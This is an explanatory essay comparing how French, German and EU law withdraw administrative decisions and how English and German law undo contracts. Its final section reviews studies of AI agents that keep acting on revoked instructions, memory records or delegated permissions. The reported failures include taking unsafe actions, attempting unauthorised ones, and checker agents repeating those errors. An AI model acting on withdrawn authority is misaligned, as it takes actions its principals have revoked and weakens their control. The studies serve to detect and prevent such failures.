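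If a decision gave someone rights, a French authority can normally end or withdraw it on its own initiative only if the decision was unlawful, and only within four months of making it. The four-month limit comes from the *Ternon* case. In December 1983 a region issued an order that entitled an employee to a permanent public post. It refused to give effect to the order in March 1988 and formally withdrew it in 1995. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treated the 1988 refusal as the withdrawal, more than four years after the order. It held that this was too late because an authority has four months to withdraw an explicit individual decision that creates rights, according to the text of the ruling published by AP-HP (2001), the Paris hospital authority.

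A year later, in *Soulier*, the court extended the limit to decisions that grant money. In August 1992 a mayor had awarded a pay supplement to an employee who was ineligible because of long-term leave. The mayor withdrew it in June 1993. The court held that the award created rights even though the mayor should have refused it (Fuchs 2003, *L'attribution de la NBI est créatrice de droits*). The withdrawal was unlawful, but the mayor could still end the supplement for the future.

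Subsidies with conditions are less secure, because article L242-2 lets an authority withdraw them at any time if the recipient did not respect the conditions. *Fiche 2. Subventions*, a Conseil d'État guide to subsidy law, adds that the authority must have set the conditions by the date of the grant, must hear the recipient before withdrawing the subsidy, and must respond in proportion to the breach. An association that receives a subsidy must also promise to respect the principles of the Republic. If it breaks this promise, it must repay the money, but the Constitutional Council ruled in 2021 that it can keep what it received for the period before the breach.

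### The German scheme, step by step

German law first distinguishes decisions by whether they are lawful. *Rücknahme* (withdrawal) removes an unlawful decision, and *Widerruf* (revocation) removes a lawful one. English translations use "withdrawal" for both *Rücknahme* and the French *retrait*, although a *Rücknahme*, unlike a *retrait*, may take effect only for the future.

Even an unlawful decision becomes final if nobody challenges it in time. A model exam answer from the legal publisher Mohr Siebeck (2026) describes the two sections on withdrawal and revocation, 48 and 49 of the Administrative Procedure Act, as exceptions to this finality. In the English translation of the Act archived by UNHCR, an official who finds an unlawful decision would go through these steps:

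1. If the error is very grave and obvious, the decision never had any effect, and there is nothing to withdraw.
2. If the decision only imposed a burden, such as an excessive fee, the authority may withdraw it for the past or for the future.
3. If the decision granted money, the authority can't withdraw it to the extent that the recipient relied on it and this reliance deserves protection when weighed against the public interest. It usually does if the recipient has used the money, or has made financial arrangements that it would be unreasonable to make them cancel.
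4. Recipients lose this protection if they used deception, threats or bribery, or gave substantially wrong or incomplete information. They also lose it if they knew the decision was unlawful or failed to notice through gross negligence. The authority then normally withdraws the decision from the start.
5. The authority has one year to act after learning of the facts that justify withdrawal. There is no such limit for deception, threats or bribery.

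Someone who gives wrong information by honest mistake therefore loses the protection for reliance but still benefits from the one-year limit.

Under section 48, an authority may withdraw a permit or other decision that doesn't grant money even if the holder relied on it, but it must compensate the holder for the resulting loss if the reliance deserves protection. If it withdraws Dana's market licence, for example, the compensation can't exceed what keeping the licence would have been worth. Durner adds in *B.VII. Bestandskraft, Widerruf und Rücknahme von Verwaltungsakten*, a set of lecture slides, that the cause of the error must lie outside the holder's sphere.

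It makes sense to treat money and permits differently, because leaving a mistaken grant in place costs the public a fixed sum, while a mistaken building permit may do harm for decades. France also has a special rule for building permits, but it makes them harder to withdraw, allowing only three months, according to Banque des Territoires. The German approach seems better for permits, since an authority that discovers a serious error in the fourth month can still act, and an innocent holder doesn't bear the whole cost.

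Under Section 49, an authority can revoke a lawful decision that grants a benefit only on listed grounds, and normally only for the future. It may do so, for example, if it reserved the right to, if the recipient failed to meet an obligation attached to the decision, or if revocation is necessary to prevent serious harm to the common good. If it revokes the decision to prevent such harm or because the facts or the law changed, it has to compensate the recipient for reliance that deserves protection. If the decision granted money for a particular purpose, the authority can revoke it retroactively when the recipient used the money for something else or failed to meet an attached obligation.

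When an authority cancels a decision retroactively, section 49a requires the recipient to return what they received. The authority sets the amount in a written decision, using the Civil Code's rules on unjust enrichment. Recipients who no longer have the money or anything gained from it can raise this as a defence, unless they knew why the decision was defective or were grossly negligent in not knowing. Recipients also owe interest, but the authority may waive it if they were not at fault and repay on time.

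### From *Algera* to *De Compte*

The European Court of Justice first faced this question in *Algera and Others v Common Assembly* (1957). The assembly of the European Coal and Steel Community had admitted several employees to its permanent staff and assigned them grades, and then tried to withdraw those decisions. The treaty had no rule on this, so the judges turned to the laws of the member states. They concluded that an institution can't in principle withdraw a lawful decision that gives someone rights, but can withdraw an unlawful one within a reasonable time.

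The court also held that a defect in one part of a decision does not justify withdrawing all of it, unless the rest makes no sense without that part. The assembly had set the employees' grades without involving a committee that had to take part, which made the grading unlawful but not their admission to the staff. The institution also had to pay damages for wrongly withdrawing a valid appointment.

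*Algera* emphasised time, and later cases gave more weight to reliance. *Henri de Compte v European Parliament* (European Court of Justice, 1997) concerned a former accounting officer who had fallen ill from the stress of accusations about irregularities in the Parliament's accounts. On 24 January 1991 the Parliament recognised this as an occupational disease and awarded him more than nine million Belgian francs. In March its staff warned him that the award might be unlawful, because an illness counts as occupational only if it arises from performing one's duties lawfully. On 18 April the Parliament withdrew the award retroactively.

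A lower court upheld the withdrawal, since less than three months had passed and the warning had undermined De Compte's confidence in the award. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that he had been entitled to rely on the decision from the day he was notified of it and that a later warning could not end that entitlement. He had not given false information, and no public interest outweighed his own. The Court of Justice therefore didn't need to decide whether three months was a reasonable time.

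### A subsidy Dana should not have received

Suppose Dana's town offers traders 10,000 euros to refit their stalls if they earn less than 30,000 euros a year. Dana truthfully reports an income of 40,000 euros, but an official misreads the limit and approves the grant. Unaware of the mistake, Dana spends half the money on a new counter. Three months after the grant, the town notices the mistake and wants its money back.

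The table gives the likely result in France and Germany, and under *De Compte* if an EU institution had made the grant. Each row after the first changes one fact in the original case.

| Facts | France | Germany | EU institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Repays 10,000 euros | Repays 5,000 euros | Probably keeps everything |
| Dana lied about the income | Repays 10,000 euros | Repays 10,000 euros | Repays 10,000 euros |
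| Dana has not spent or committed any of the money | Repays 10,000 euros | Repays 10,000 euros | Probably keeps everything |
| The town notices only after two years | Keeps everything | Repays 5,000 euros | Probably keeps everything |

France is the strictest in the original case because its code has no reliance test within the first four months. After that, the town can't withdraw the grant, even if Dana still has 5,000 euros in the bank. There is an exception that lets the town withdraw a subsidy at any time if a condition was not met, and the town might argue that the income limit was such a condition. But the exception better suits recipients who fail to do what they promised. If it also covered an official's mistake about who qualifies, little would remain of the rule in *Soulier*, where the mayor had a duty to refuse the supplement.

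In Germany, Dana keeps the half already spent and returns the rest. The result is the same after two years because the one-year limit starts only when the town learns the facts. If the town had known them for more than a year, Dana would keep everything.

The result in the EU column is less certain, because a court might find a public interest that outweighs Dana's. But *De Compte* suggests that Dana could win without having spent anything. De Compte won even though the Parliament withdrew its decision before paying him.

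In France, a recipient who has to repay a grant already spent may be able to sue the authority for its mistake. In 1999 the city of Dijon gave an association one million francs (about 152,000 euros) to move and extend a Catholic university centre. A court annulled the grant because the councillors had not received a required briefing note before the vote. The association repaid the money and sued. In 2005 a court awarded it about 174,000 euros for the lost grant and its financing costs, and the city appealed repeatedly. The Conseil d'État's *Recrutement tour extérieur de membres du corps des tribunaux administratifs* (2024), an exam paper for future judges, includes the case. Since 2016, the Conseil d'État has let an authority avoid this sequence of repayment and compensation by making a new decision to award the grant that corrects the procedural error.

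### What decides whether the past is reopened?

The legality of the original decision matters most. If Dana had qualified for the money and spent it as agreed, the town could not reclaim it in any of the three systems merely because the town now preferred to repair the roads. An authority can reclaim money only if its decision was defective or the recipient breached the terms.

Of the changes in the table, only Dana's lie leads to full repayment everywhere. In France, an authority can withdraw a decision obtained by fraud at any time. The effect of carelessness varies by country. If the application form had stated the income limit directly above Dana's signature, a German court might find gross negligence and order full repayment. The French limit protects even a careless recipient, provided there was no fraud.

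The two countries also count the time limit for withdrawal from different points. The French limit runs from the date of the decision, so anyone can work out the last day, but Dana might owe 10,000 euros one day and nothing the next. The German limit runs from when officials knew enough to act. The German rule follows Dana's actual reliance more closely, but it leaves unspent money open to a claim for years and leads to disputes about when officials knew enough. The French rule is better for small grants, where a lawsuit could cost more than the subsidy, and the German rule is better for large sums.

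Reliance protects only people who benefit from a decision. If the town had charged Dana too high a fee, Dana would be unlikely to object to the town withdrawing it. German authorities can therefore withdraw unlawful burdens without the restrictions that protect benefits. A document from the Assemblée nationale describes a similar rule in French case law after *Ternon*, under which authorities could at any time withdraw unlawful decisions that created no rights.

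A decision can also benefit one person and burden another, such as a permit for a building that blocks a neighbour's light. Under section 50 of the German Act, the usual protection for the permit holder does not apply if the neighbour has challenged the permit and the authority or a court sets it aside in those proceedings. Until the dispute is over, the holder has less reason to assume the permit will stand.

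### Does protecting reliance keep unlawful advantages alive?

The main criticism of protecting reliance is that an official's mistake can override the law. A parliament or town council decides who should receive public money, but someone outside that group can keep it because an official made an error. Another trader with the same 40,000-euro income, whose application the town correctly refused, gets nothing. In *De Compte*, the European Parliament argued that an authority's error about the applicable rule can never create a legitimate expectation. Its objection is easy to understand, because the man kept an award for an illness brought on by disciplinary proceedings that the courts had found justified.

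The usual reply is that people must be able to trust official decisions. *Algera* presumes that a decision is valid once an authority has adopted it. Dana can't be expected to check the official's legal work, but the town can train its staff and review its files. If recipients bore the risk of official mistakes, careful people would leave grants unspent for years, which would defeat the purpose of giving them. The protection is also limited, because recipients who lied to get a decision lose it and an authority can often stop future payments, as in *Soulier*.

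This reply is convincing when only the public budget loses, because the authority that made the mistake then pays for it. It explains the German result better than it explains the result in *De Compte*. Dana would be worse off than before the grant if the town reclaimed money already spent on the counter, but returning unspent money would only take away a windfall.

The reply is weaker when an unlawful advantage harms someone else, as EU law on state aid recognizes. If a government gives a company a large subsidy without notifying the European Commission, and the Commission finds it incompatible with the single market, the government must recover the money to restore the earlier competitive position. Otherwise, competitors would continue to suffer from a mistake they neither made nor could have prevented. France's four-month limit does not prevent recovery. Dana's grant would normally be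 too small to count as state aid, since the general threshold is 300,000 euros over three years.

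## What must be returned when a contract is undone?

When a contract is undone, each side may have to give something back, because both have usually handed something over. A public grant moves money in only one direction, so undoing it means working out how much the recipient must repay.

English law has two main ways of undoing a contract. Rescission, like annulment, unwinds the contract from the start, so the parties return what they received. Termination, like a repeal with a savings clause, releases them from future obligations but leaves existing rights and debts in place.

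### One word for two remedies

English judges long used "rescission" for both remedies, and the confusion could deprive an innocent seller of damages. The House of Lords separated the two in *Johnson v Agnew*, decided in 1979 but usually cited as a 1980 case. In November 1973 Adeline Agnew agreed to buy a property, Sheepcote Grange, for £117,000, but she never completed the purchase. The sellers obtained a court order requiring her to complete it. Before they could enforce the order, their mortgage lenders took the property and sold it to others. The sellers then asked for damages instead.

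An 1879 case, *Henty v Schroder*, was an obstacle to the sellers' claim for damages. According to a brief report, the judge had said that a seller can't have a contract "rescinded" and also claim damages for its breach. That makes sense for rescission from the start, because nobody can break a contract that never existed. But these sellers were terminating a contract that Agnew had broken. In his speech in *Johnson and another v Agnew*, printed in Estates Gazette, Lord Wilberforce explained that such a contract had existed and then ended. Agnew had still breached it, so she owed damages.

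He relied on the Australian judge Owen Dixon, who wrote in 1933 that after a termination for breach "rights are not divested or discharged which have already been unconditionally acquired". Section 16 of the Interpretation Act similarly protects rights acquired under a repealed statute. After fraud, however, Dixon thought the law should return the parties, as far as possible, to their positions before the contract.

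The House of Lords also changed the date for calculating the damages. Courts normally use the date of the breach, but these sellers had reasonably kept trying to complete the sale. The judges chose 3 April 1975, when a lender first agreed to sell part of the land and the original sale became impossible.

### Why the ground matters

Rescission undoes a contract because of a defect in how it was made, such as fraud, some kinds of mistake, or a misrepresentation (a false statement that persuades someone to agree). The misled party did not properly consent to the terms, so the parties' positions before the contract are a better guide to what each side deserves than the terms are.

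When someone breaks a sound contract, the other party is entitled to what the contract promised, so damages aim to put them in the position they would have been in if it had been performed. Someone who made a bad bargain therefore usually does better from rescission, while someone who made a good one does better from termination and damages.

Rescission also imposes duties on the person who asks for it. In *Deutsche Bank v Unitech Global* (2016), the bank claimed about $177 million from a borrower, who argued that it had taken the loan because the bank falsely implied that LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, was genuine. Davies and Hare explain in *Limits of rescission for misrepresentation* that even if the borrower was right, it would have to return the outstanding loan of about $120 million. The Court of Appeal held that the borrower should pay this sum before the trial, since it would owe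 at least that much whoever won.

### Three ways out of a German contract

German law uses three remedies where English law uses two. The table is based on the Federal Ministry of Justice's official translation of the *German Civil Code*.

| Remedy | Typical ground | What happens to the past |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance (section 142) | Mistake, deceit or threats when making the contract | The contract counts as void from the outset |
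| Withdrawal (section 346) | The other side fails to perform, usually even after extra time | Both sides return what they received |
| Notice (section 314) | A compelling reason to end a continuing contract, such as a lease | What the parties have already done stands |

Avoidance is the closest to English rescission. A person who was deceived can avoid a contract within a year of discovering the deceit. Someone who made a mistake must act without undue delay and compensate the other side for losses from relying on the contract. Suppose a seller mistypes a price and then avoids the sale. If the buyer has already paid to hire a van, the seller owes the cost of the van, up to the amount the buyer would have gained from the sale. The buyer gets no compensation if the mistake should have been obvious.

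Withdrawal fits the English division less neatly, because it responds to a later breach but still requires the parties to return goods and money. The translation calls it "rescission", which adds to the confusion. The contract does not become void, and the party who withdraws can also claim damages. English law reaches a similar result when a buyer rejects faulty goods in time and recovers the price. A breach can therefore lead to mutual return without the contract being treated as if it never existed.

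### When the goods can't go back as they were

English courts traditionally refused rescission in four situations:

- The parties could no longer return what they had received.
- The misled party learned the truth and chose to keep the contract.
- Too much time had passed.
- Someone else had acquired rights in the property in good faith.

If courts applied the first of these bars strictly, it would protect dishonest sellers, since almost anything a buyer uses will change. In *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate Company* (1878), the House of Lords let a company return a mine that it had already worked. A court that can't restore the old position exactly should do what is "practically just", often by using money to make up the difference.

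*Salt v Stratstone* (2015) applied this to a car. In 2007 Geoffrey Salt paid £21,895 for a Cadillac that the dealer had described as "brand new". According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the car was two years old and had been in a collision. Salt tried to return it in 2008, after defects appeared, but the dealer refused. He learned its history only from documents disclosed in the lawsuit, and added a claim for rescission in 2011. *The Court of Appeal clarifies the law on remedies for misrepresentation*, in The In-House Lawyer, reports that the first judge awarded him £3,250 in damages. On a first appeal Salt won the right to return the car and recover the price, and the Court of Appeal upheld that result.

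The dealer argued that nobody could restore the old position, because the car had been unregistered when Salt bought it and was now registered. The court replied that registration changed the car's legal status but not the physical car. Salt's use of the car did not prevent rescission either, because a buyer can pay for that benefit. Delay alone did not prevent it. The judges doubted *Leaf v International Galleries* (1950), in which a buyer could not return a painting wrongly attributed to Constable five years after buying it. They held that lapse of time should count only under the doctrine of laches, which covers delay that makes the claim unfair.

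Davies and Hare think the seller who made the false statement should bear the fall in the car's value. CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies when damages are recoverable in lieu of rescission* notes that the buyer must not be unjustly enriched, but that the seller has to claim and prove any deduction for depreciation. Henderson Chambers' *Rubbing salt in the wound* (2015) adds that a court can order an inquiry to settle the figures. Charging a buyer in full both for using a car and for the wear caused by that use would wrongly count the same loss twice. German law avoids this after a withdrawal by making the buyer pay for the benefit of use but not for ordinary wear.

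Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a judge can keep a contract in force and award damages instead of rescission if the false statement was not fraudulent. In *Salt*, the Court of Appeal also held that judges can do this only while rescission is still available. A buyer who has lost the right to rescind may therefore get nothing if the seller had good reason to believe the statement. This is another reason to keep the bars to rescission narrow.

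A contract's own wording can also make rescission harder. Banks often include a clause saying they made no representations, and English courts may hold a customer to it even if both sides knew it was untrue. Davies and Hare worry that small companies will be afraid to rescind. A party can declare rescission without asking a court first, but may have broken the contract if the declaration turns out to be unjustified.

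### Buyers further down the line

The fourth bar protects people who had no part in the original deal. On 12 January 1960, Caldwell sold his car to a swindler who paid with a worthless cheque. Caldwell went to the police the next day. A finance company bought the car in good faith on 15 January and later sold it to another.

According to the judgment on BAILII, a free database of British and Irish cases, a contract induced by fraud is valid until the victim rescinds it. Until then, the swindler can pass on ownership. If Caldwell had rescinded only after 15 January, the finance company would have owned the car. The Court of Appeal ruled against the later buyers because it found that he had rescinded on 13 January by going to the police, even though the swindler did not know about it.

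This is hard on them, because they had no way of knowing about Caldwell's visit to the police. In German law, an avoided contract is void from the outset, whenever it is avoided, and the later buyer's protection depends mainly on what they knew. A buyer of land can rely on the land register unless it contains an objection or the buyer knows it is wrong. German law also protects good-faith buyers of goods that the owner handed over voluntarily. Section 142 treats a buyer who knew, or should have known, that a contract was voidable as having known that it was void.

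The German approach is fairer. Both the owner and the later buyer are innocent, but the owner chose to hand over the car for a cheque. The buyer's good faith works like Dana's veteran status in the market example, because it provides a separate ground for ownership when the first sale fails. The original owner can still claim money from the swindler, though the claim may be worthless.

### One sale, undone in two ways

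Suppose Dana orders ten fridges at 1,000 euros each, to be delivered and paid for in two batches of five. The first five arrive and Dana pays 5,000 euros. Over six months, Dana gets 250 euros' worth of use from them. Dana also damages one, which lowers its value by 200 euros, and sells another to a café for 900 euros. The price of a similar new fridge rises to 1,200 euros.

In the first version of the story, Dana rescinds the contract because the seller said the fridges were new when they were second-hand. In the second, the fridges were as promised, but Dana terminates the contract because the seller refuses to deliver the other five. The table shows the likely results in English law.

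| Item | Rescission for misrepresentation | Termination for breach |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros already paid | Seller refunds it | Seller keeps it |
| Four fridges Dana still has | Go back to the seller | Stay with Dana |
| Use worth 250 euros | Dana pays for it | Dana owes nothing |
| Damage of 200 euros | Dana pays for it | Dana bears the loss |
| Fridge sold for 900 euros | Café keeps it; Dana pays the seller 900 euros | Café keeps it; Dana keeps the 900 euros |
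| Five undelivered fridges | Neither side owes anything | Seller pays 1,000 euros in damages |
| Balance | Seller pays 3,650 euros | Seller pays 1,000 euros |

After rescission, Dana has paid 5,000 euros and received 900 from the café and 3,650 from the seller. The net cost of 450 euros covers the use and the damage, and the seller bears any other fall in value. A strict view of the old bars to rescission might have prevented it because the fridge is missing, but a court following *Salt* would probably accept money in its place.

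If the contract is terminated, Dana can claim as damages the extra 200 euros that Dana must now pay for each of the five missing fridges. Rescission does not cover this extra expense, because it is meant to return the parties to their position before the order. Dana might be able to claim other losses separately if the seller lied or was careless.

In Germany, the result in the second version would normally be the same as under English termination. After partial delivery, a buyer can withdraw from the whole contract only if the delivered part is of no interest to them, and Dana can use five fridges. If Dana needed a matching set of ten, Dana could withdraw from the whole contract. Dana would then owe 250 euros for use and 1,000 for the resold fridge, because the Code bases the fridge's value on the contract price. Dana would owe nothing for the damage because Dana took the usual care. The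 seller would pay 3,750 euros, plus any damages.

If prices fall to 800 euros, rescission becomes better for Dana. Termination then brings no damages for the missing fridges, but rescission still returns 1,000 euros for each one delivered, and Dana can buy a replacement for 200 euros less. Davies and Hare say that claimants must choose promptly and may not wait to see how things turn out. Otherwise Dana could keep quiet about the false statement and rescind only if prices fell, speculating at the seller's expense.

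### Relationships that nobody can unwind

Mutual return works badly when people have spent years working together. Suppose Dana and a friend run several stalls as partners, and after two years Dana discovers that the friend lied about old debts to get Dana to agree to the partnership. Taken literally, section 142 would mean the partnership never existed. But the partners have bought stock, borrowed money and paid staff, and neither can get back the hours they put in.

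Once a defective partnership has started business, German courts let the deceived partner end it but treat it as valid until then. The partners then wind it up by paying its debts and dividing what is left. This protects suppliers, who should not lose their claims because one partner lied to the other. England's Partnership Act 1890 allows rescission for fraud, but the firm's creditors still come first. The deceived partner has a claim on what remains, and the dishonest one must cover the firm's debts.

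Employment raises the same problem. If a worker got a job by lying about a qualification and then worked for six months, the employer can't return that work. A court could put a value on every hour, but the result would often be close to the wage. German courts instead treat the contract as valid for the time worked, so the worker keeps the wages, and the employer can end the contract immediately. They make exceptions, for example when the work itself was illegal.

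The Civil Code takes a similar approach when the basis of a contract collapses. Under section 313, a party who can't reasonably be held to the contract may normally withdraw from it, but if the contract is a continuing one, the party may instead end it for the future by giving notice. Section 142, which governs avoidance, has no such exception. Egle's book *Die „ex tunc“-Nichtigkeit von Dauerschuldverhältnissen nach § 142 Abs. 1 BGB* (2020) examines how avoidance should affect continuing contracts.

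Even if the partnership's past is treated as valid, Dana can still claim damages for any loss the lie caused. Dana's friend keeps two years of profits from a partnership that began with a deception, which arguably rewards the lie, but the friend also worked for those profits. A claim for damages deals with the lie directly, without upsetting every dealing with suppliers, lenders and staff who knew nothing about it, as declaring the partnership void would.

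## Do AI agents stop acting on a revoked instruction?

An AI agent that keeps following a withdrawn instruction keeps producing new effects, so deciding which earlier actions to undo is of little use until the agent stops. After a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) withdraws an instruction, it may remain in the conversation, in a memory the agent searches later, or in permissions the agent has passed on to other agents. Researchers tested all three cases in 2026 and found failures in each.

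### Changes of mind within a conversation

Suppose Dana tells an assistant to write customer notices in capitals and later drops the requirement. Both messages stay in the conversation, and the assistant has to infer that the second cancels the first.

Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, asked models to add several empty helper functions to a program and then withdrew one of the requests. A small model still added the withdrawn function in about 1% of cases when there were two requests, and in 40% when there were eight. Stronger models almost never added it.

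*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including recent commercial ones, on 414 tasks. In one task, a customer buys four bags, considers buying two instead, and then accepts or rejects the change. Only the final answer counted.

| What happens in the conversation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 55.4% |
| User clarifies a requirement without changing it | 51.0% |
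| User proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| User proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

Much of the drop comes from the extra conversation. Accepting a change is the closest of these cases to revoking an instruction, and it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than clarification did. The effect also varied, and on tasks that called software tools, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did slightly better after a change than without one.

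Reminding a model which rules have been withdrawn can make it more likely to follow them. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) gave a small model a list of current rules, with the withdrawn ones under a "do not follow" heading. It still followed 38% of the withdrawn rules, compared with 13% when it had no list and 15% when the list contained only current rules. They also trained the model to keep its own record of the rules the user had withdrawn. The record was correct in 92% of turns for familiar kinds of rules, but the model followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before training. Further training, on pairs of responses that did and did not follow a withdrawn rule, reduced the 13% rate to 9%.

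Zhu found that a one-sentence note about the withdrawal helped, so reminders don't always do harm. But rewriting the whole conversation as a single list of the rules in force helped about three times as much. Rewriting seems safer, and it resembles publishing a consolidated statute without its repealed sections.

### Old policies in an agent's memory

Many agent memory systems use soft revocation, marking an outdated record as invalid but keeping it, much as a bitemporal legal database does. But the mark has no effect if the agent's search doesn't check for it.

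Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems. They loaded each one with a revoked policy that allowed a risky action and a replacement that prohibited it. In one scenario, for example, the old policy let staff send personal data to outside vendors. An agent then received an ordinary question, searched the memory and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The study covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination. Revocation failed in three ways:

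- **The system never recorded it.** When the researchers supplied plain text saying that one policy had replaced another, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies and marked neither as revoked.
- **The system recorded it but hid the mark.** Zep returned revoked records without their status, so an application using Zep could not filter them out.
- **The system showed the mark, but its search ignored it.** Graphiti did this by default. Mem0 did it only after the researchers switched off its default filter.

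The researchers could measure the full effect only for the last kind of failure, using Graphiti and the altered version of mem0. Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The search ranked the revoked policy above its replacement every time, perhaps because the old policies used more absolute wording. When the search left out records marked as revoked, agents took the unsafe action in 0 of 1,620 trials.

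The agents did not know they were acting on a revoked policy, because they received the text of both policies without dates or marks. Telling them to disregard outdated facts therefore helped little, and the rate of unsafe actions fell only to 37.2%. More capable models did no better as a group. Rates ranged from 15% to 60% across models, and both extremes came from the cheaper, faster ones.

The 43.1% rate applies to stores that ignore their own marks and is not an average for the five products. In the same test, mem0 led to no unsafe actions with its default filter on. The rate also varied widely by scenario. It was 81% where the agent's standing instructions did not mention the risky action and 13% where they prohibited it, though the two groups differed in other ways too.

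For stores without usable marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. On Zep, it reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810. An early version inferred which record was older from the order of the search results. In one test, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. Marking a record when someone revokes it is much more reliable than inferring the revocation later.

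### When the agent has written down its own conclusions

Agents can still act on a revoked instruction when a filter removes every revoked record, if another agent has already acted on the instruction and saved a note of its decision. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by storing such notes as ordinary, current records and giving other agents related tasks with the filter on. Those agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs, because the filter removed the old policy but not the note based on it. The rate was 8% to 13% when the notes went through Graphiti's normal intake process, which discarded most of them.

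A second agent that checks the first one's work offers little protection if both search the same unfiltered memory. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the second agent chose it too, although it never saw the first agent's proposal.

The note is a derived effect of the revoked policy. Governatori and Rotolo's logic finds such effects with a dependence set, and *ClawMMU* (2026) describes a similar method for agent memory. Each page of memory has a counter that goes up whenever its owner revokes or corrects the page. A new note stores the current counters of every page it came from, directly or indirectly. When an agent later uses the note, the system compares the stored counters with the current ones. If a stored counter is lower, the note is based on a page that has since been revoked or corrected. Unrelated notes remain usable.

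This would catch the agent's note about its decision, but the counter goes up the same way for every kind of revocation. If a town repeals its licence rule, Dana still has a licence, and an agent should keep its note of that. The system would also have to record whether the removal was an annulment or a repeal.

### Memories that nobody checks

An agent may have a link to an up-to-date source and never open it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents inherited six one-line memories about a business. According to one, a targeted discount had lost customers and should not be repeated. A newer record had withdrawn this warning, but the agents could check only two of the six sources before deciding.

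The agents checked the source of the warning in about one episode in five and followed the withdrawn warning in 75% to 77% of their decisions. These agents erred by being too cautious, whereas the agents in the policy tests relied on permissions that had ended. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show agents the right source, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

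That remedy requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date. A more practical remedy was to add one sentence telling agents to check memories that state a limit on a possible action. In a store with three such memories, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. But the outdated limit happened to apply to the most tempting action, so the instruction might work less well in other cases. Agents that could check four of the six sources chose the right one 89% of the time without any special instruction.

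Outdated memories can be worse than none. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the correct choice of tool was reversed partway through. After the reversal, a system that kept all its memories active succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for one with no memory and 95% for one that revoked contradicted memories. Simple fixed programs made the choices in these tests, so the results show how much damage old memories can do but not how a language model would respond to them.

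### Permissions that depend on other permissions

Suppose an organisation lets Agent 1 export data, and Agent 1 passes this permission to Agent 2, which schedules an export. The organisation then revokes Agent 1's permission before the export runs. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show that a list of current permissions is not enough to decide whether the export should go ahead.

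They compare World A, where Agent 2's permission came only from Agent 1, with World B, where the organisation had also given Agent 2 permission directly. Before the revocation, both agents may export data in both worlds, and chains of grants connect the same participants. Afterwards, the system must refuse the export in World A but allow it in World B, because the direct grant is independent support, like Dana's status as a veteran.

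If the organisation later restores Agent 1's permission, the effect on Agent 2 depends on how the system handles revocation. Under persistent-edge revocation, the system removes only the grant it was told to remove. Agent 1's grant to Agent 2 stays on record, has no effect while Agent 1 lacks permission, and becomes active again when Agent 1 regains it. Under cascading revocation, the system also deletes every grant made by anyone who has lost permission.

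| Can Agent 2 export data? | World A, persistent-edge | World A, cascading | World B, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the organisation revokes Agent 1's permission | No | No | Yes |
| After it restores Agent 1's permission | Yes | No, unless someone makes a new grant | Yes |

Persistent-edge revocation suspends Agent 2's permission, while cascading revocation deletes it. The persistent method is convenient if the organisation locks Agent 1 for a weekend while investigating a fault, but risky if Agent 1 returns a year later for a different job, because Agent 2 would regain a permission that nobody had reconsidered. Cascading is the better default for a permanent removal, since forgetting to renew a permission usually does less harm than restoring one by accident.

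Revocation also increases the memory a system needs. With N agents and r separate permissions, a system without revocation needs memory proportional to rN, because it only has to store whether each agent has each permission. A system with revocation needs memory proportional to rN², because it must also store who granted each permission to whom. For 100 agents and one permission, that is roughly 100 bits without revocation and 10,000 with it.

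Suppose the organisation gives a permission to Agent 1, which passes it to Agent 2, and so on down a line of ten agents. The organisation or any agent may also have given the permission directly to an agent further down, skipping those in between. There are 45 of these possible shortcuts, nine from the organisation and 36 between agents, and none of them changes who has permission today. But if all but one of the earlier participants revoke their grants to Agent 7, it can still act only if the remaining one had given it the permission directly. Since each shortcut may or may not exist, there are about 35 trillion possible histories in which the same agents have permission today, and these can require different decisions later.

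An organisation can reduce the burden by allowing each agent only one source for a permission. The memory needed then grows in proportion to rN log N, but Agent 2 could no longer fall back on the direct grant.

### Can models work out which permissions survive?

Ten thousand bits is about a kilobyte, which is trivial for a database, but a short summary of events can easily leave out the grant that matters. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases like World A and World B, and a model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

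Four open-weight models (which anyone can download) first received only a short extract of the events. They got 0 to 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision for the request, they got 15 or 16 right. The models could therefore use a correct decision when given one, but these results don't show that they could work it out themselves.

The low scores are also weak evidence of poor reasoning, because the extract could leave out the difference between the two cases. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history and none when given the extract. The two extracts in each pair were identical but had opposite correct answers, so no model could have worked out both answers from them.

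In a harder test, two models, Qwen and Gemma, had to update their own notes as permissions changed. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma solved 61, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record of the grants. Some notes had lost necessary information. In other cases the notes passed the researchers' checks, but the model still answered incorrectly.

Keeping the record of current permissions outside the model and checking it before every sensitive action is safer. In one comparison by Choi and colleagues, a model attempted eight unauthorised actions under each of two arrangements. All eight went through when the system could only advise the model, and none did when it could block them. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a system that rechecked permission at each sensitive step rejected all 112 scripted operations based on outdated authority, while one that relied on its earlier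 approval rejected none. With rechecking, legitimate work still succeeded in all 16 cases where permission was valid.

### Conclusions drawn from a revoked record

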